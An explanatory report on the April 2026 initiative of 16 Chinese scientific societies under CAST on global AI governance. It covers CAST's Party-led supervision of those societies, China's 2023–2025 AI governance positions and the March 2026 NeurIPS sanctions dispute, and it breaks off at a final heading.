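# The April 2026 initiative of Chinese scientific societies on global AI governance

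## The China Association for Science and Technology and its member societies

On 13 April 2026, 16 scientific societies jointly published a text with the official English title "Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance". In it, they called for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" global system of AI governance. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) reports that all 16 are affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of China's scientific and engineering societies. How much weight the call deserves depends a good deal on who these societies are and who oversees them.

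### CAST and its Party group

Article 1 of CAST's charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), defines it as a mass organisation of scientific and technical workers and a "people's organisation" (人民团体) under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The same article gives it the task of being a bridge between the Party and government on one side and scientists on the other. People's organisations are a fixed category in Chinese politics, distinct from ministries. The category also includes the Communist Youth League, whose head spoke on behalf of all people's organisations at CAST's national congress in July 2026, according to China Education Daily's *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议* (2026).

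The federation consists of national disciplinary societies, local associations down to the county level, and branches inside universities, institutes, hospitals and companies. It had at least 211 national societies in February 2022, when that many signed CAST's joint code of publishing ethics, *中国科协全国学会学术出版道德公约* (2022). Formally, the highest authority is a national congress, which meets every five years and elects a national committee. *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕* (Gao, 2026) reports that the July 2026 congress elected 348 committee members and amended the charter. The 2021 charter therefore still applied when the initiative came out in April. A Secretariat runs the daily business.

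Alongside these elected bodies, CAST has a Party group (党组), the committee through which the Communist Party leads an organisation that is not itself a Party organ. Article 4 of the charter gives this group the leading role in CAST, in professional work as well as Party affairs. The group sets the direction and ensures that Party policy is carried out. He Junke holds top posts in both structures, as secretary of the Party group and as executive vice-chairman of CAST and first secretary of its Secretariat, according to *Wang Guangqian attends main forum of 28th CAST annual meeting in Beijing* (2026), a notice from the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national political advisory body.

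The presidency is a more public post. Wan Gang held it for a decade and was still president in April 2026; the hydraulics scientist Wang Guangqian succeeded him in July, according to Caixin's *Hydraulics Scientist Tapped to Lead China's Top Science Association* (2026). Wang is also a vice-chairman of the advisory body. On taking office, he said that CAST's services should follow wherever the Party directs its central work, according to the state news agency's report *王光谦当选中国科协第十一届全国委员会主席* (Liu, 2026). A few days earlier, Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, had asked Party committees and governments at every level to strengthen their leadership of CAST's work. He also told science associations to strengthen "ideological guidance", according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official calls on sci-tech workers to serve country through innovation* (2026). These speeches came after the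 initiative, but the 2021 charter already contained the arrangement they describe.

### How CAST supervises a national society

Under CAST's general rules for national societies, *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019), scientists who want to found a national society must get CAST's Secretariat to agree to act as its supervising body before applying to the state authority that registers social organisations. They must also submit a written commitment on Party building, and the society's field and name may not be the same as, or similar to, those of an existing national society. In effect, each discipline gets one society, so a dissatisfied group of computer scientists, for example, could not easily set up a rival.

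To become a full member of CAST, a society needs at least 1,000 individual members, an office with paid staff, a working Party organisation and, normally, a yearly income of at least a million yuan. Full members have the right to send delegates to CAST's congress, receive project money and criticise CAST, but they must accept its leadership and carry out its decisions. They cannot leave without the approval of CAST's standing committee.

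Each society's highest authority is its members' congress, which elects the council. The congress needs two thirds of its members or delegates present, and it may not adopt or amend the society's charter by applause. Three quarters of the council must be working scientists. But CAST has control at several points. A society must ask for its approval six months before the council's term ends, and again two months before the congress that elects the new one. A council that wants to replace its president or a vice-president must propose the change to CAST before voting on it. The council must also include a "considerable proportion" of Party members, and the society's Party organisation answers to a Party committee that CAST runs for scientific societies.

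CAST's penalties for a badly run society are, in order of severity, a summons for its leaders, an order to reform, a formal warning and expulsion. For serious breaches of law or discipline, CAST can ask the state to strike a society off the register. A society under penalty may not apply for CAST's project funds.

The societies get their money from dues, donations, government and private grants, and fees for services. Many also depend on a "support unit", a host organisation that must supply the office with people, materials and funds. CAST's own grants are modest but may matter to a small office. CAST's *2022年科协深化改革试点示范与研究项目申报指南* (2022), a call for proposals, offered 300,000 yuan for each project in one set, and the first topic listed was how societies can change their idea of service and take part in governing science and technology.

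CAST also supervises academic meetings. In November 2022 it sent every national society *关于进一步加强学术会议规范管理的五条措施* (2022), a short order on conferences. Organisers must assess ideological and public-opinion risks in advance, check keynote speakers and what they plan to present, and obtain the required approval before inviting anyone from abroad, even to attend online. The order also encourages free exploration and open dispute, which organisers have to reconcile with these controls.

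### What CAST can give or withhold

CAST matters to individual researchers mainly because it distributes recognition. Under its charter, it helps bring Chinese journals up to world standard, gives awards, recommends people for honours, and arranges for societies to take over government tasks such as nominating work for national science prizes. It also recommends candidates for membership of the academies, the highest rank in Chinese academia. Caixin's *人事观察｜中国科协换届 王光谦接替万钢任主席* (2026) lists among its related coverage a 2023 report on ten things CAST forbids in that work.

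Younger scientists meet CAST through its talent programmes. Under the revised rules for its doctoral scheme, CAST's *中国科协青年科技人才培育工程博士生专项计划管理办法* (2026), applicants should love their country and have good "political quality", and in principle should be Chinese nationals no older than 30. Entrants could also attend courses at CAST's Party school. CAST's *2025年中国科协党校（科技人才学院）"领航计划"青年科技人才国情研修活动报名通知* (2025) announced 50 courses for that year, with roughly 3,850 places based on planned class sizes. The courses covered Party theory and the management of scientific societies, and included research visits. One stated aim was to make participants feel they belong to CAST.

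CAST selects people for honours and programmes, and so decides which achievements count towards them. This gives it some influence over where Chinese researchers publish and which meetings they attend, though it has no legal power to forbid either. It used this influence shortly before the initiative. In late March 2026, according to Xinhua, CAST and several societies announced boycotts of NeurIPS, a leading international AI conference, over its use of a US sanctions list.

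### The 16 signatories and the drafting of the text

Press reports named only the best-known signatories. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) listed four: the Chinese Association of Automation, whose field is control engineering; the Chinese Institute of Electronics; the China Computer Federation, the national society for computer science; and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. The complete list is in a footnote to *《全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议》正式发布*, a copy of the text on the portal NetEase.

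| Signatory | Chinese name |
|---|---|
| Chinese Association of Automation | 中国自动化学会 |
| China Instrument and Control Society | 中国仪器仪表学会 |
| China Graphics Society | 中国图学学会 |
| Chinese Institute of Electronics | 中国电子学会 |
| China Computer Federation | 中国计算机学会 |
| China Institute of Communications | 中国通信学会 |
| China Simulation Federation | 中国仿真学会 |
| China Society of Image and Graphics | 中国图象图形学学会 |
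| Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | 中国人工智能学会 |
| Chinese Institute of Command and Control | 中国指挥与控制学会 |
| Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research | 中国密码学会 |
| Chinese Association for Science of Science and S&T Policy Research | 中国科学学与科技政策研究会 |
| China Editology Society of Science Periodicals | 中国科学技术期刊编辑学会 |
| International Society for Digital Earth | 国际数字地球协会 |
| World Robot Cooperation Organization | 世界机器人合作组织 |
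| International Coalition of Intelligent Manufacturing | 国际智能制造联盟 |

The Hangzhou Digital Economy Federation posted this copy from a user account, so the footnote is not an official record. It is probably right, because it lists exactly 16 names, including all four of Jiang's, and the text above it matches the version CAST published through its own channel, *全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议* (2026).

Jiang wrote of 16 Chinese associations, but only 13 on the list are ordinary national societies. The last three have "international" or "world" in their names. No company or university signed. The "Global Science and Technology Society" named in the English title does not exist. In the Chinese title, "global" modifies "AI governance", and the authors are called "science and technology societies".

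Accounts differ on who brought the 16 together. CAST's introductory note says they drafted the text jointly "under the organisation of CAST" (在中国科协组织下). Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* says the China Science and Technology Policy Research Association organised the release, and CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* says the same association coordinated the initiative. The name looks like a loose translation of 中国科学学与科技政策研究会, a society for the study of science policy that is twelfth in the table. That society held its annual working meeting in Chongqing two weeks before the release, according to Huanqiu's *中国科学学与科技政策研究会2026年度工作会议暨常务理事会在渝举行* (2026).

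CAST's note should settle who drafted the text, because it comes from the parent body and is about the drafting, whereas Digital Watch was describing the release. Both accounts can be true if the policy society arranged the publicity, including the expert comments that Digital Watch quotes, though this is a guess. Either way, the coordination took place within CAST's system.

### What an "initiative" is

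The Chinese verb 倡议 (*changyi*) means to propose something publicly and call on others to join in, and the noun refers to a document that does this. Any organisation can issue one. The Chinese government's 2023 statement of principles, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, uses the word in its title and again in the phrase "we call for" before the list of principles. The 211 societies used the verb in February 2022 when they asked authors, reviewers and editors to follow their publishing code. Universities, companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, and a Shanghai district government used a *changyi*, West Bund Dialogue's *发起倡议* (2024), to launch a discussion network on AI safety.

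The April 2026 initiative creates no legal duty. An initiative does not go through a legislature, and this one has no deadlines, penalties or body to check compliance. Its closing paragraph describes what societies "should" do.

CAST can also give its member societies binding instructions. In its 2022 conference order, it told them to comply (请遵照执行) and named the party responsible for each kind of meeting. Its 2019 general rules include a section on penalties. CAST could have sent a similar notice requiring the societies to set up ethics committees for AI research, but it chose to ask them instead.

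A request from above can still spread quickly among the societies. On the afternoon of 13 April, the association of science educators for young people, which belongs to CAST but is not one of the 16, reposted the text with an editor's note urging science teachers to put its ideas into practice. The pressure to comply is social and institutional rather than legal, and its strength will vary from society to society.

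### Are the societies independent of the state?

English-language reports have called CAST both "non-governmental" and "government-affiliated", and both labels have some basis. CAST is formally outside the government. Its charter commits it to independence and the democratic running of associations, and describes its foreign work as *minjian* (民间), roughly "people-to-people" or non-governmental. Its member societies are separate legal persons that own their property, and scientists join and leave them freely. The Fujian Department of Civil Affairs' model charter for provincial science societies, *社会团体章程示范文本（科技类社会团体）*, similarly describes the society as a voluntary, non-profit association of its members.

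Two clauses later, that model upholds the Party's overall leadership. At the national level, the Party leads CAST and CAST leads the societies, whose presidents, congresses and departure it must approve. CAST's charter lists state appropriations first among its sources of income. The Party oversees even the *minjian* work abroad. CAST's *2026 Plenary Meeting of the China National Committee* (2026) reports, for example, that a member of the Party group addressed the Chinese committee for the International Science Council, the worldwide federation of scientific bodies, in May 2026.

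"Non-governmental" is therefore an accurate description of legal form but misleading about who has control. "Government-affiliated" is more accurate, although it emphasizes the government when authority runs through the Party.

In the release that Digital Watch summarised, the societies describe science and technology associations as professional, neutral and cross-border. "Professional" is fair, given the membership rules and the share of working scientists on the councils. "Cross-border" has some support, since societies may admit foreign members and three of the signatories are international bodies. "Neutral" is much harder to accept, because article 3 of the 2019 rules requires every national society to uphold the authority of the Party's central leadership, and the initiative opens by endorsing China's official position on AI governance. A society could still hold that position on its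 merits, and many Chinese computer scientists probably do.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the 16 societies each reached their own judgement. A society that disagreed would have had to refuse a text organised by the body that approves its president, so the 16 names are weak evidence of separate judgements. They are even weaker evidence of what the members think, because the 2019 rules let a society's president sign important documents on its behalf and do not require a members' vote on a public statement.

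## China's official position on global AI governance, 2023 to early 2026

Over the previous two and a half years, the Chinese government had worked out the position that the societies endorsed. It set out its principles in October 2023, took the part about developing countries to the UN General Assembly in 2024, and in July 2025 published an action plan and proposed a new international organisation. None of the three texts is legally binding, and the later ones leave out some of the first one's sharpest points.

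### The 2023 government initiative

China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in its overseas infrastructure programme, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The official English translation, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023), has a preamble and 11 points. In the preamble, the government calls for "open, fair, and efficient governing mechanisms". For "efficient", the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Chinese text has 有效, which is better translated as "effective", the word in the societies' English slogan.

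The first point is that AI should be "people-centered", meaning that it should increase human wellbeing, keep society safe and respect "the rights and interests of humanity". The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the text.

The Chinese government says that anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. The Chinese version is a little stronger, since it says suppliers must also accept the other country's jurisdiction and objects to countries exploiting a technological advantage in AI for these purposes, which is a clearer reference to the United States. Taken literally, though, the rule on suppliers would also apply to Chinese exporters.

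The most political point is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. The government opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In Chinese diplomacy, "unilateral coercive measures" usually means sanctions and export controls that a country imposes without UN approval.

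The government's language on military AI is much weaker. It says countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude", but it proposes no ban, limit or inspection. It is more specific about civilian risks and wants testing based on the level of risk, an ethics review system, and AI that "always remains under human control".

In the last point, China supports discussing, within the UN framework, the creation of an international body to govern AI. It does not specify the body's powers or membership, so in 2023 China had committed only to taking part in discussions.

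### The 2024 UN resolution on capacity building

China next proposed a resolution on capacity building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to develop and regulate AI. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024 as *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), and Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the United States supported it. That March, China had co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI along with 122 other countries, according to The Financial Express' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing gap in access* (2024).

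In the resolution, the member states agree to narrow the gap in AI between and within countries. They encourage richer countries to provide more money, training and technical help, to set up joint laboratories, and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so nobody has to hand over technology against their will. They also call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and ask the UN Secretary-General to report on the problems developing countries face. The resolution does not cover military uses and sets no amounts or deadlines for aid.

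The resolution differs considerably from the 2023 government initiative. In it, member states affirm several times that AI must respect human rights, and the word "sovereignty" does not appear. The closest it comes is a series of references to countries' own "needs, policies and priorities", although Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty. Presumably China accepted the softer wording to get a text that everyone could support. In one line, member states also express concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. China may have had export controls in mind, and the United States could accept the line because it considers its own controls lawful.

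That September, China and Zambia hosted a meeting at the UN, where China announced a plan to implement the resolution. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended, according to Geopolitechs. China (2025) later reprinted the plan in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology. Most of the plan's ten actions begin with wording such as "China is ready to". The firmest is a promise to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

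### The 2025 action plan

The World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai, published the 2025 action plan on 26 July 2025. It is not entirely clear who adopted the plan. More than 40 countries and international organisations sent senior representatives to the meeting, according to WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, thanked "all countries for their contributions to its adoption". But the plan has no list of signatories, so it is safest to treat it as a Chinese document.

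China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan has 13 headings: opportunities, innovation, use in industry, digital infrastructure, an open ecosystem, data, energy and the environment, standards, use by public bodies, safety, the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation), capacity building, and governance that includes companies and researchers. It contains many more practical proposals than the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

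| Subject | 2023 government initiative | 2025 action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Norms and standards "based on broad consensus" | Faster work on security, industry and ethics standards, with a role for three international standards bodies; a common standard for computing power |
| Data | Privacy, data security, accurate data | Also a lawful and free flow of data, jointly built datasets, and perhaps a global platform for sharing data |
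| Safety | Testing by level of risk; AI always under human control | Testing by level of risk; sharing of threat information, emergency response, traceable AI services |
| Developing countries | More say in governance; cooperation and assistance | Joint laboratories, training, shared datasets, mutual recognition of safety assessments, events that match suppliers with buyers |

The plan also makes the earlier idea of a UN institution more specific by supporting a scientific panel and a dialogue between governments, both under the UN. The panel and the dialogue are for study and discussion and have no power to regulate.

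The plan omits several of the 2023 points. It does not mention military AI or repeat the objection to exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures, and has only a mild call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also omits the sentence about AI always remaining under human control, though "safety and controllability" is among its stated principles. It calls for an open flow of technology only for "non-sensitive" resources, which would let any government, including the American one, decide what to hold back.

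### The proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization

On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably to be headquartered in Shanghai. Chronicle.lu reported that Li told the conference that global AI governance was "still fragmented" and that countries should form a widely accepted framework as soon as possible.

Ma gave WAICO three goals. It would connect supply with demand and remove barriers to cooperation between countries, help developing countries build up their own AI, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. China hoped this coordination would gradually lead to a global framework and international standards, according to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025).

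In 2023 China had spoken of an institution within the UN framework. WAICO would stand outside it, although Ma promised that it would complement the UN's work and that the UN would remain the "main channel". The two positions are formally compatible, but a separate organisation based in Shanghai gives China much more influence over the agenda than a UN body would. Few details were public in 2025, as Asia Times noted a year later. Xi Jinping then put the proposal to a multilateral leaders' summit, according to the Global AI Innovation Governance Center. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

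### The interests behind the position

American export controls explain much of the wording. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, on the grounds that they could strengthen its military. When Li proposed WAICO, he did not name the United States, but he complained of a shortage of chips and limits on the exchange of talent, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*).

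Although a declaration against technology barriers will not get China any chips, it may make export controls harder to defend diplomatically, especially if other countries also see themselves as victims. Chinese scholars often make this wider case. Xiao (2026) argues in *China's vision for global AI governance* that governance should not become a tool of "technological containment". Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that export controls and technology alliances leave smaller countries with fewer choices and raise the cost of working across borders.

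Developing countries matter to China both as supporters at the UN and as customers. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová suggests that WAICO may do less to shape principles than to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions" and open markets for Chinese AI. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero points to China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. She thinks Beijing wants to make them the global default, although giving them away leaves Chinese companies with little profit.

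The United States left China plenty of room to build influence in the Global South. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that American policy abroad concentrated on export controls and a few wealthy partners, and mostly overlooked the Global South. Basu adds that the Trump administration cut its cyber diplomacy and left several international groups. Even so, Basu judged in May 2026 that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy or its proposed institutions. The signing of the WAICO agreement two months later made part of that judgement out of date. Still, a government can join for the training and technology without sharing China's views on how states should control AI.

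Concern inside China about AI safety is also real, though hard to separate from the rivalry with the United States. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe how leading Chinese experts set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

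Yao and colleagues discuss loss of control at length. They worry that without an agreed test for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), governments could act too late, or act too early and stifle useful work. They recommend firm international limits on the worst risks, with people keeping the final say over strategic decisions. They also observe that development has become the main theme of AI policy in many countries. The 2025 action plan fits that description, as only one of its 13 headings is mainly about safety.

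### The argument over sovereignty and representation

Critics object mainly to what sovereignty would mean in practice. Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control, and wants international norms to match its domestic rules. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, similarly argues in the CEIAS collection that China's idea of sovereignty would leave digital governance largely free of international human rights law, and that China prefers talks between governments to processes that also include civil society.

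The 2023 text gives this criticism some support. If a supplier must obey the laws of the country it sells to, with no exception for human rights, a government that wants AI for censorship or surveillance can demand it. But the rule could also protect a small country from foreign companies, including Chinese ones, which is probably part of its appeal.

The second objection is about where countries make the rules. Basu writes that China increasingly believes it can control the UN, and expects China to use WAICO to agree positions with friendly governments before taking them to the UN. This is plausible, since every state has one vote in the General Assembly and many developing countries have close ties with Beijing. However, the 2024 resolution is weak evidence for this view, because the text China got adopted by consensus contained a lot of human rights language and also had United States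 support.

China replies that the existing forums leave most countries out. In December 2024 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, rejected rules "formulated by a small number of countries" and the creation of "small circles", China Daily reported. Ma made a similar point at a UN meeting on 25 September 2025, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the speech published by the ministry, he said AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations".

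The best-known figure on participation in international AI governance comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose expert members served in a personal capacity. The report covered seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7, the G20 and the OECD (whose members are mostly rich countries) and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 193 countries in the regional groups the report counted, 118 had joined none. These included 48 of 54 African countries and 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states.

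The figure of 118 countries outside all seven initiatives is genuine, but the body that compiled it left out purely regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and both General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Including these would have made AI governance look less exclusive. Some of the seven initiatives also came from groups with restricted membership. China is not one of the 118, since it belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley declaration. Its complaint about representation is still fair, but bringing in the missing governments would not answer Caster's objection, which is about how governments treat their own citizens.

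## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute of March 2026

Three weeks before the societies published their initiative, the argument over American restrictions spread to academic publishing. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is the largest of the three main machine-learning conferences. In 2025 it drew roughly 25,000 people and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submitted papers, according to KrASIA. A non-profit foundation in California runs the conference, so US law applies to it even when it meets abroad, as it was due to do in Sydney in 2026.

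### From the handbook to the apology

On Monday 23 March, NeurIPS published its 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers, with a new passage on who could submit. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis for AI practitioners, reproduces the original wording. NeurIPS wrote that US sanctions prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people who represented "sanctioned institutions", so it could not accept papers from those institutions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that NeurIPS showed which institutions it meant by linking to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions compliance, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions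 Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

The China Computer Federation responded on Wednesday 25 March. In a statement quoted in a Guangming Daily report on Huanqiu, it accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and called on all Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to the conference or do reviewing or other academic work for it. It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals if the organisers did not promptly correct their mistake. The Chinese Association of Automation also urged its members to stay away, according to *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Star. Both societies signed the initiative in April.

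NeurIPS first replied on 26 March, without apologising. It said the rule was "about legal requirements that apply to the NeurIPS Foundation" and that it was taking legal advice, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). The same day, CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", Tang reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) for the business news service Yicai.

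Researchers outside China also objected. The Transmitter reported that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution or sanctioned country, refused to review papers that year. According to the summary published with Caixin's article, Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, a NeurIPS reviewer since 2020, also declined to review, and two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference.

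On Friday 27 March, CAST stopped funding travel to the conference and stopped recognising its papers in CAST's own projects. NeurIPS apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a government tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had corrected the link and clarified the text.

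CAST probably acted before it knew of the apology. Yicai Global (2026) reported CAST's decision at 11:06 on 27 March, presumably Beijing time, when it was still Thursday evening in California. The time difference would also explain why WIRED dates the decision to Thursday.

### What US law required

The sanctions at issue rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which OFAC enforces. OFAC keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN list). When it adds a person or organisation, their assets under US jurisdiction are frozen, and Americans and American organisations may no longer deal with them. The ban covers services, even free ones, so the NeurIPS Foundation, as an American organisation, may not provide services to anyone on the list, even at a conference in Australia.

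It is harder to say whether reviewing a paper is a service. NeurIPS treats it as one, presumably because the conference assigns reviewers, passes their comments to authors and publishes the result. No court has ruled on the point, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The Act exempts "informational materials" from sanctions, but that exemption protects finished works and may not cover the help an author receives in producing one. In a 2024 court settlement, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at public conferences was not a prohibited service, subject to conditions including that no money change hands and nobody give technical assistance.

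A 2004 decision points towards a more lenient reading. OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from countries under US embargo. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American engineering society and publisher, could therefore keep reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter. According to Caixin's summary, heavily rewriting a paper or co-writing it with a sanctioned party could still count as a prohibited service.

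Conference reviewers rarely do either. NeurIPS's statement that peer review for SDNs is "strictly prohibited" therefore sounds more certain than the law is, although OFAC could reasonably be stricter with a person it has listed by name than with an ordinary scientist in an embargoed country. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* is also too certain when it calls the ban on serving SDNs a hard legal limit. That is true of services in general, but the paper leaves open whether peer review is a service. A cautious lawyer would still advise a foundation to refuse the papers, since breaking sanctions law would harm it much more than turning away a few authors.

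Chinese computer scientists had a similar dispute with IEEE in 2019. After the US Department of Commerce placed Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies, IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The China Computer Federation protested then too. According to The Star, IEEE lifted the restriction after strong opposition from Chinese academics. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* instead attributes the reversal to the Commerce Department's clarification that its export rules did not cover peer review. The two accounts are compatible, since the protests gave IEEE a reason to seek an answer and the clarification allowed it to lift the restriction.

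That clarification did not help NeurIPS, because it concerned export controls, which are legally separate from OFAC's sanctions. OFAC had published nothing similar when the analysis appeared on 28 March 2026. NeurIPS had therefore corrected its rule based on its own reading of the law, and could change it again if OFAC became stricter. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born neuroscientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

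### Which Chinese institutions the rule affected

The search tool in the first handbook covered both the SDN list and milder lists, including the list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Americans may not trade these companies' publicly listed securities, but the restriction does not apply to reviewing their papers. An author who typed "Huawei" into the tool would still have got a match, and the handbook's phrase "sanctioned institutions" did not indicate that such a match should be ignored.

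| US list | Main effect | Chinese examples | Under the corrected NeurIPS rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Frozen assets; no dealings with Americans | About 873 entities, according to Tang | Papers refused |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Americans may not trade their listed securities | Huawei, SMIC | Papers accepted |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Limits on exports of American technology | Huawei | Papers accepted, unless the institution is also an SDN |

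Much of the press coverage mixed these lists up. The company profiles beside Caixin's article, labelled "AI generated, for reference only", put Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision on the SDN list. They are wrong about at least Huawei and SMIC, because the correction would not have let those two back in if they were SDNs. On 27 March, Tang wrote in Yicai Global that NeurIPS had barred institutions on the SDN list, while another Yicai Global report that day named the Entity List.

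WIRED says the linked database included the Entity List, and that the rule would have affected researchers at Tencent as well as Huawei. This is doubtful, because the Entity List belongs to the Commerce Department and OFAC's tool searches the Treasury's own lists. The distinction matters most for universities. The Star names Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University among institutions sanctioned by "various" US agencies, but that does not mean they are on a Treasury list. Caixin's summary says no Chinese university was publicly on the SDN list. The first rule probably affected companies most, but NeurIPS had referred to "sanctions and trade restrictions" in general, so a researcher at Beihang had good reason to worry.

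The corrected rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, is narrower. NeurIPS will consider papers from institutions classed as "Non-SDN", but not from SDNs or anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The rule does not define affiliation or explain how NeurIPS checks for it. A university professor who advises an SDN-listed company could presumably fall under it. The *NeurIPS Main Track Handbook* (2026) asks authors to declare all recent affiliations, even part-time consulting, to find conflicts of interest, so the organisers would have the information to apply the rule.

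The narrower rule may still exclude more people than press descriptions of the SDN list suggest. WIRED describes the list as mainly for terrorist groups and criminal organisations, and The Wire China mentions drug traffickers and terrorists. If Tang's figure of 873 Chinese entities is roughly right, many of them must be ordinary businesses, although few are likely to write machine-learning papers.

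### What CAST withheld

CAST's *Statement* (2026) announced that from 27 March the association would accept no applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026, and would instead spend the funds on Chinese conferences or on international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". CAST would also no longer recognise papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as "representative achievements" in applications for CAST-funded projects. Representative achievements are the few best works on which a Chinese applicant asks to be judged.

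As an exception, CAST would still recognise the academic influence of such papers if the relevant Chinese national societies had evaluated them fairly and by academic standards. An author could therefore regain some credit for a NeurIPS paper by having a society such as the China Computer Federation assess it. CAST did not say how societies should assess papers or whether an assessed paper could support a project application. The exception reduced the harm to Chinese authors, but it also moved the judgement of their work from the conference's reviewers to bodies that CAST supervises.

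These measures were narrower than many reports suggested. CAST's statement covers only its own projects and one year's conference, and leaves universities and other funders free to count the papers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, by contrast, says that CAST's recognition directly affects tenure reviews, grants and institutional rankings. Unlike the federation, CAST did not tell anyone to stop submitting or reviewing. But it has a say in honours and academy nominations, so a researcher who hoped for either might well have taken the statement as a warning.

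The federation tied its threat to a demand that NeurIPS restore the right of *all* institutions to submit, while CAST named no condition for restoring funding or recognition. NeurIPS met the federation's demand only in part, because it still refuses submissions from SDNs.

### A mistake, or American law over a world forum

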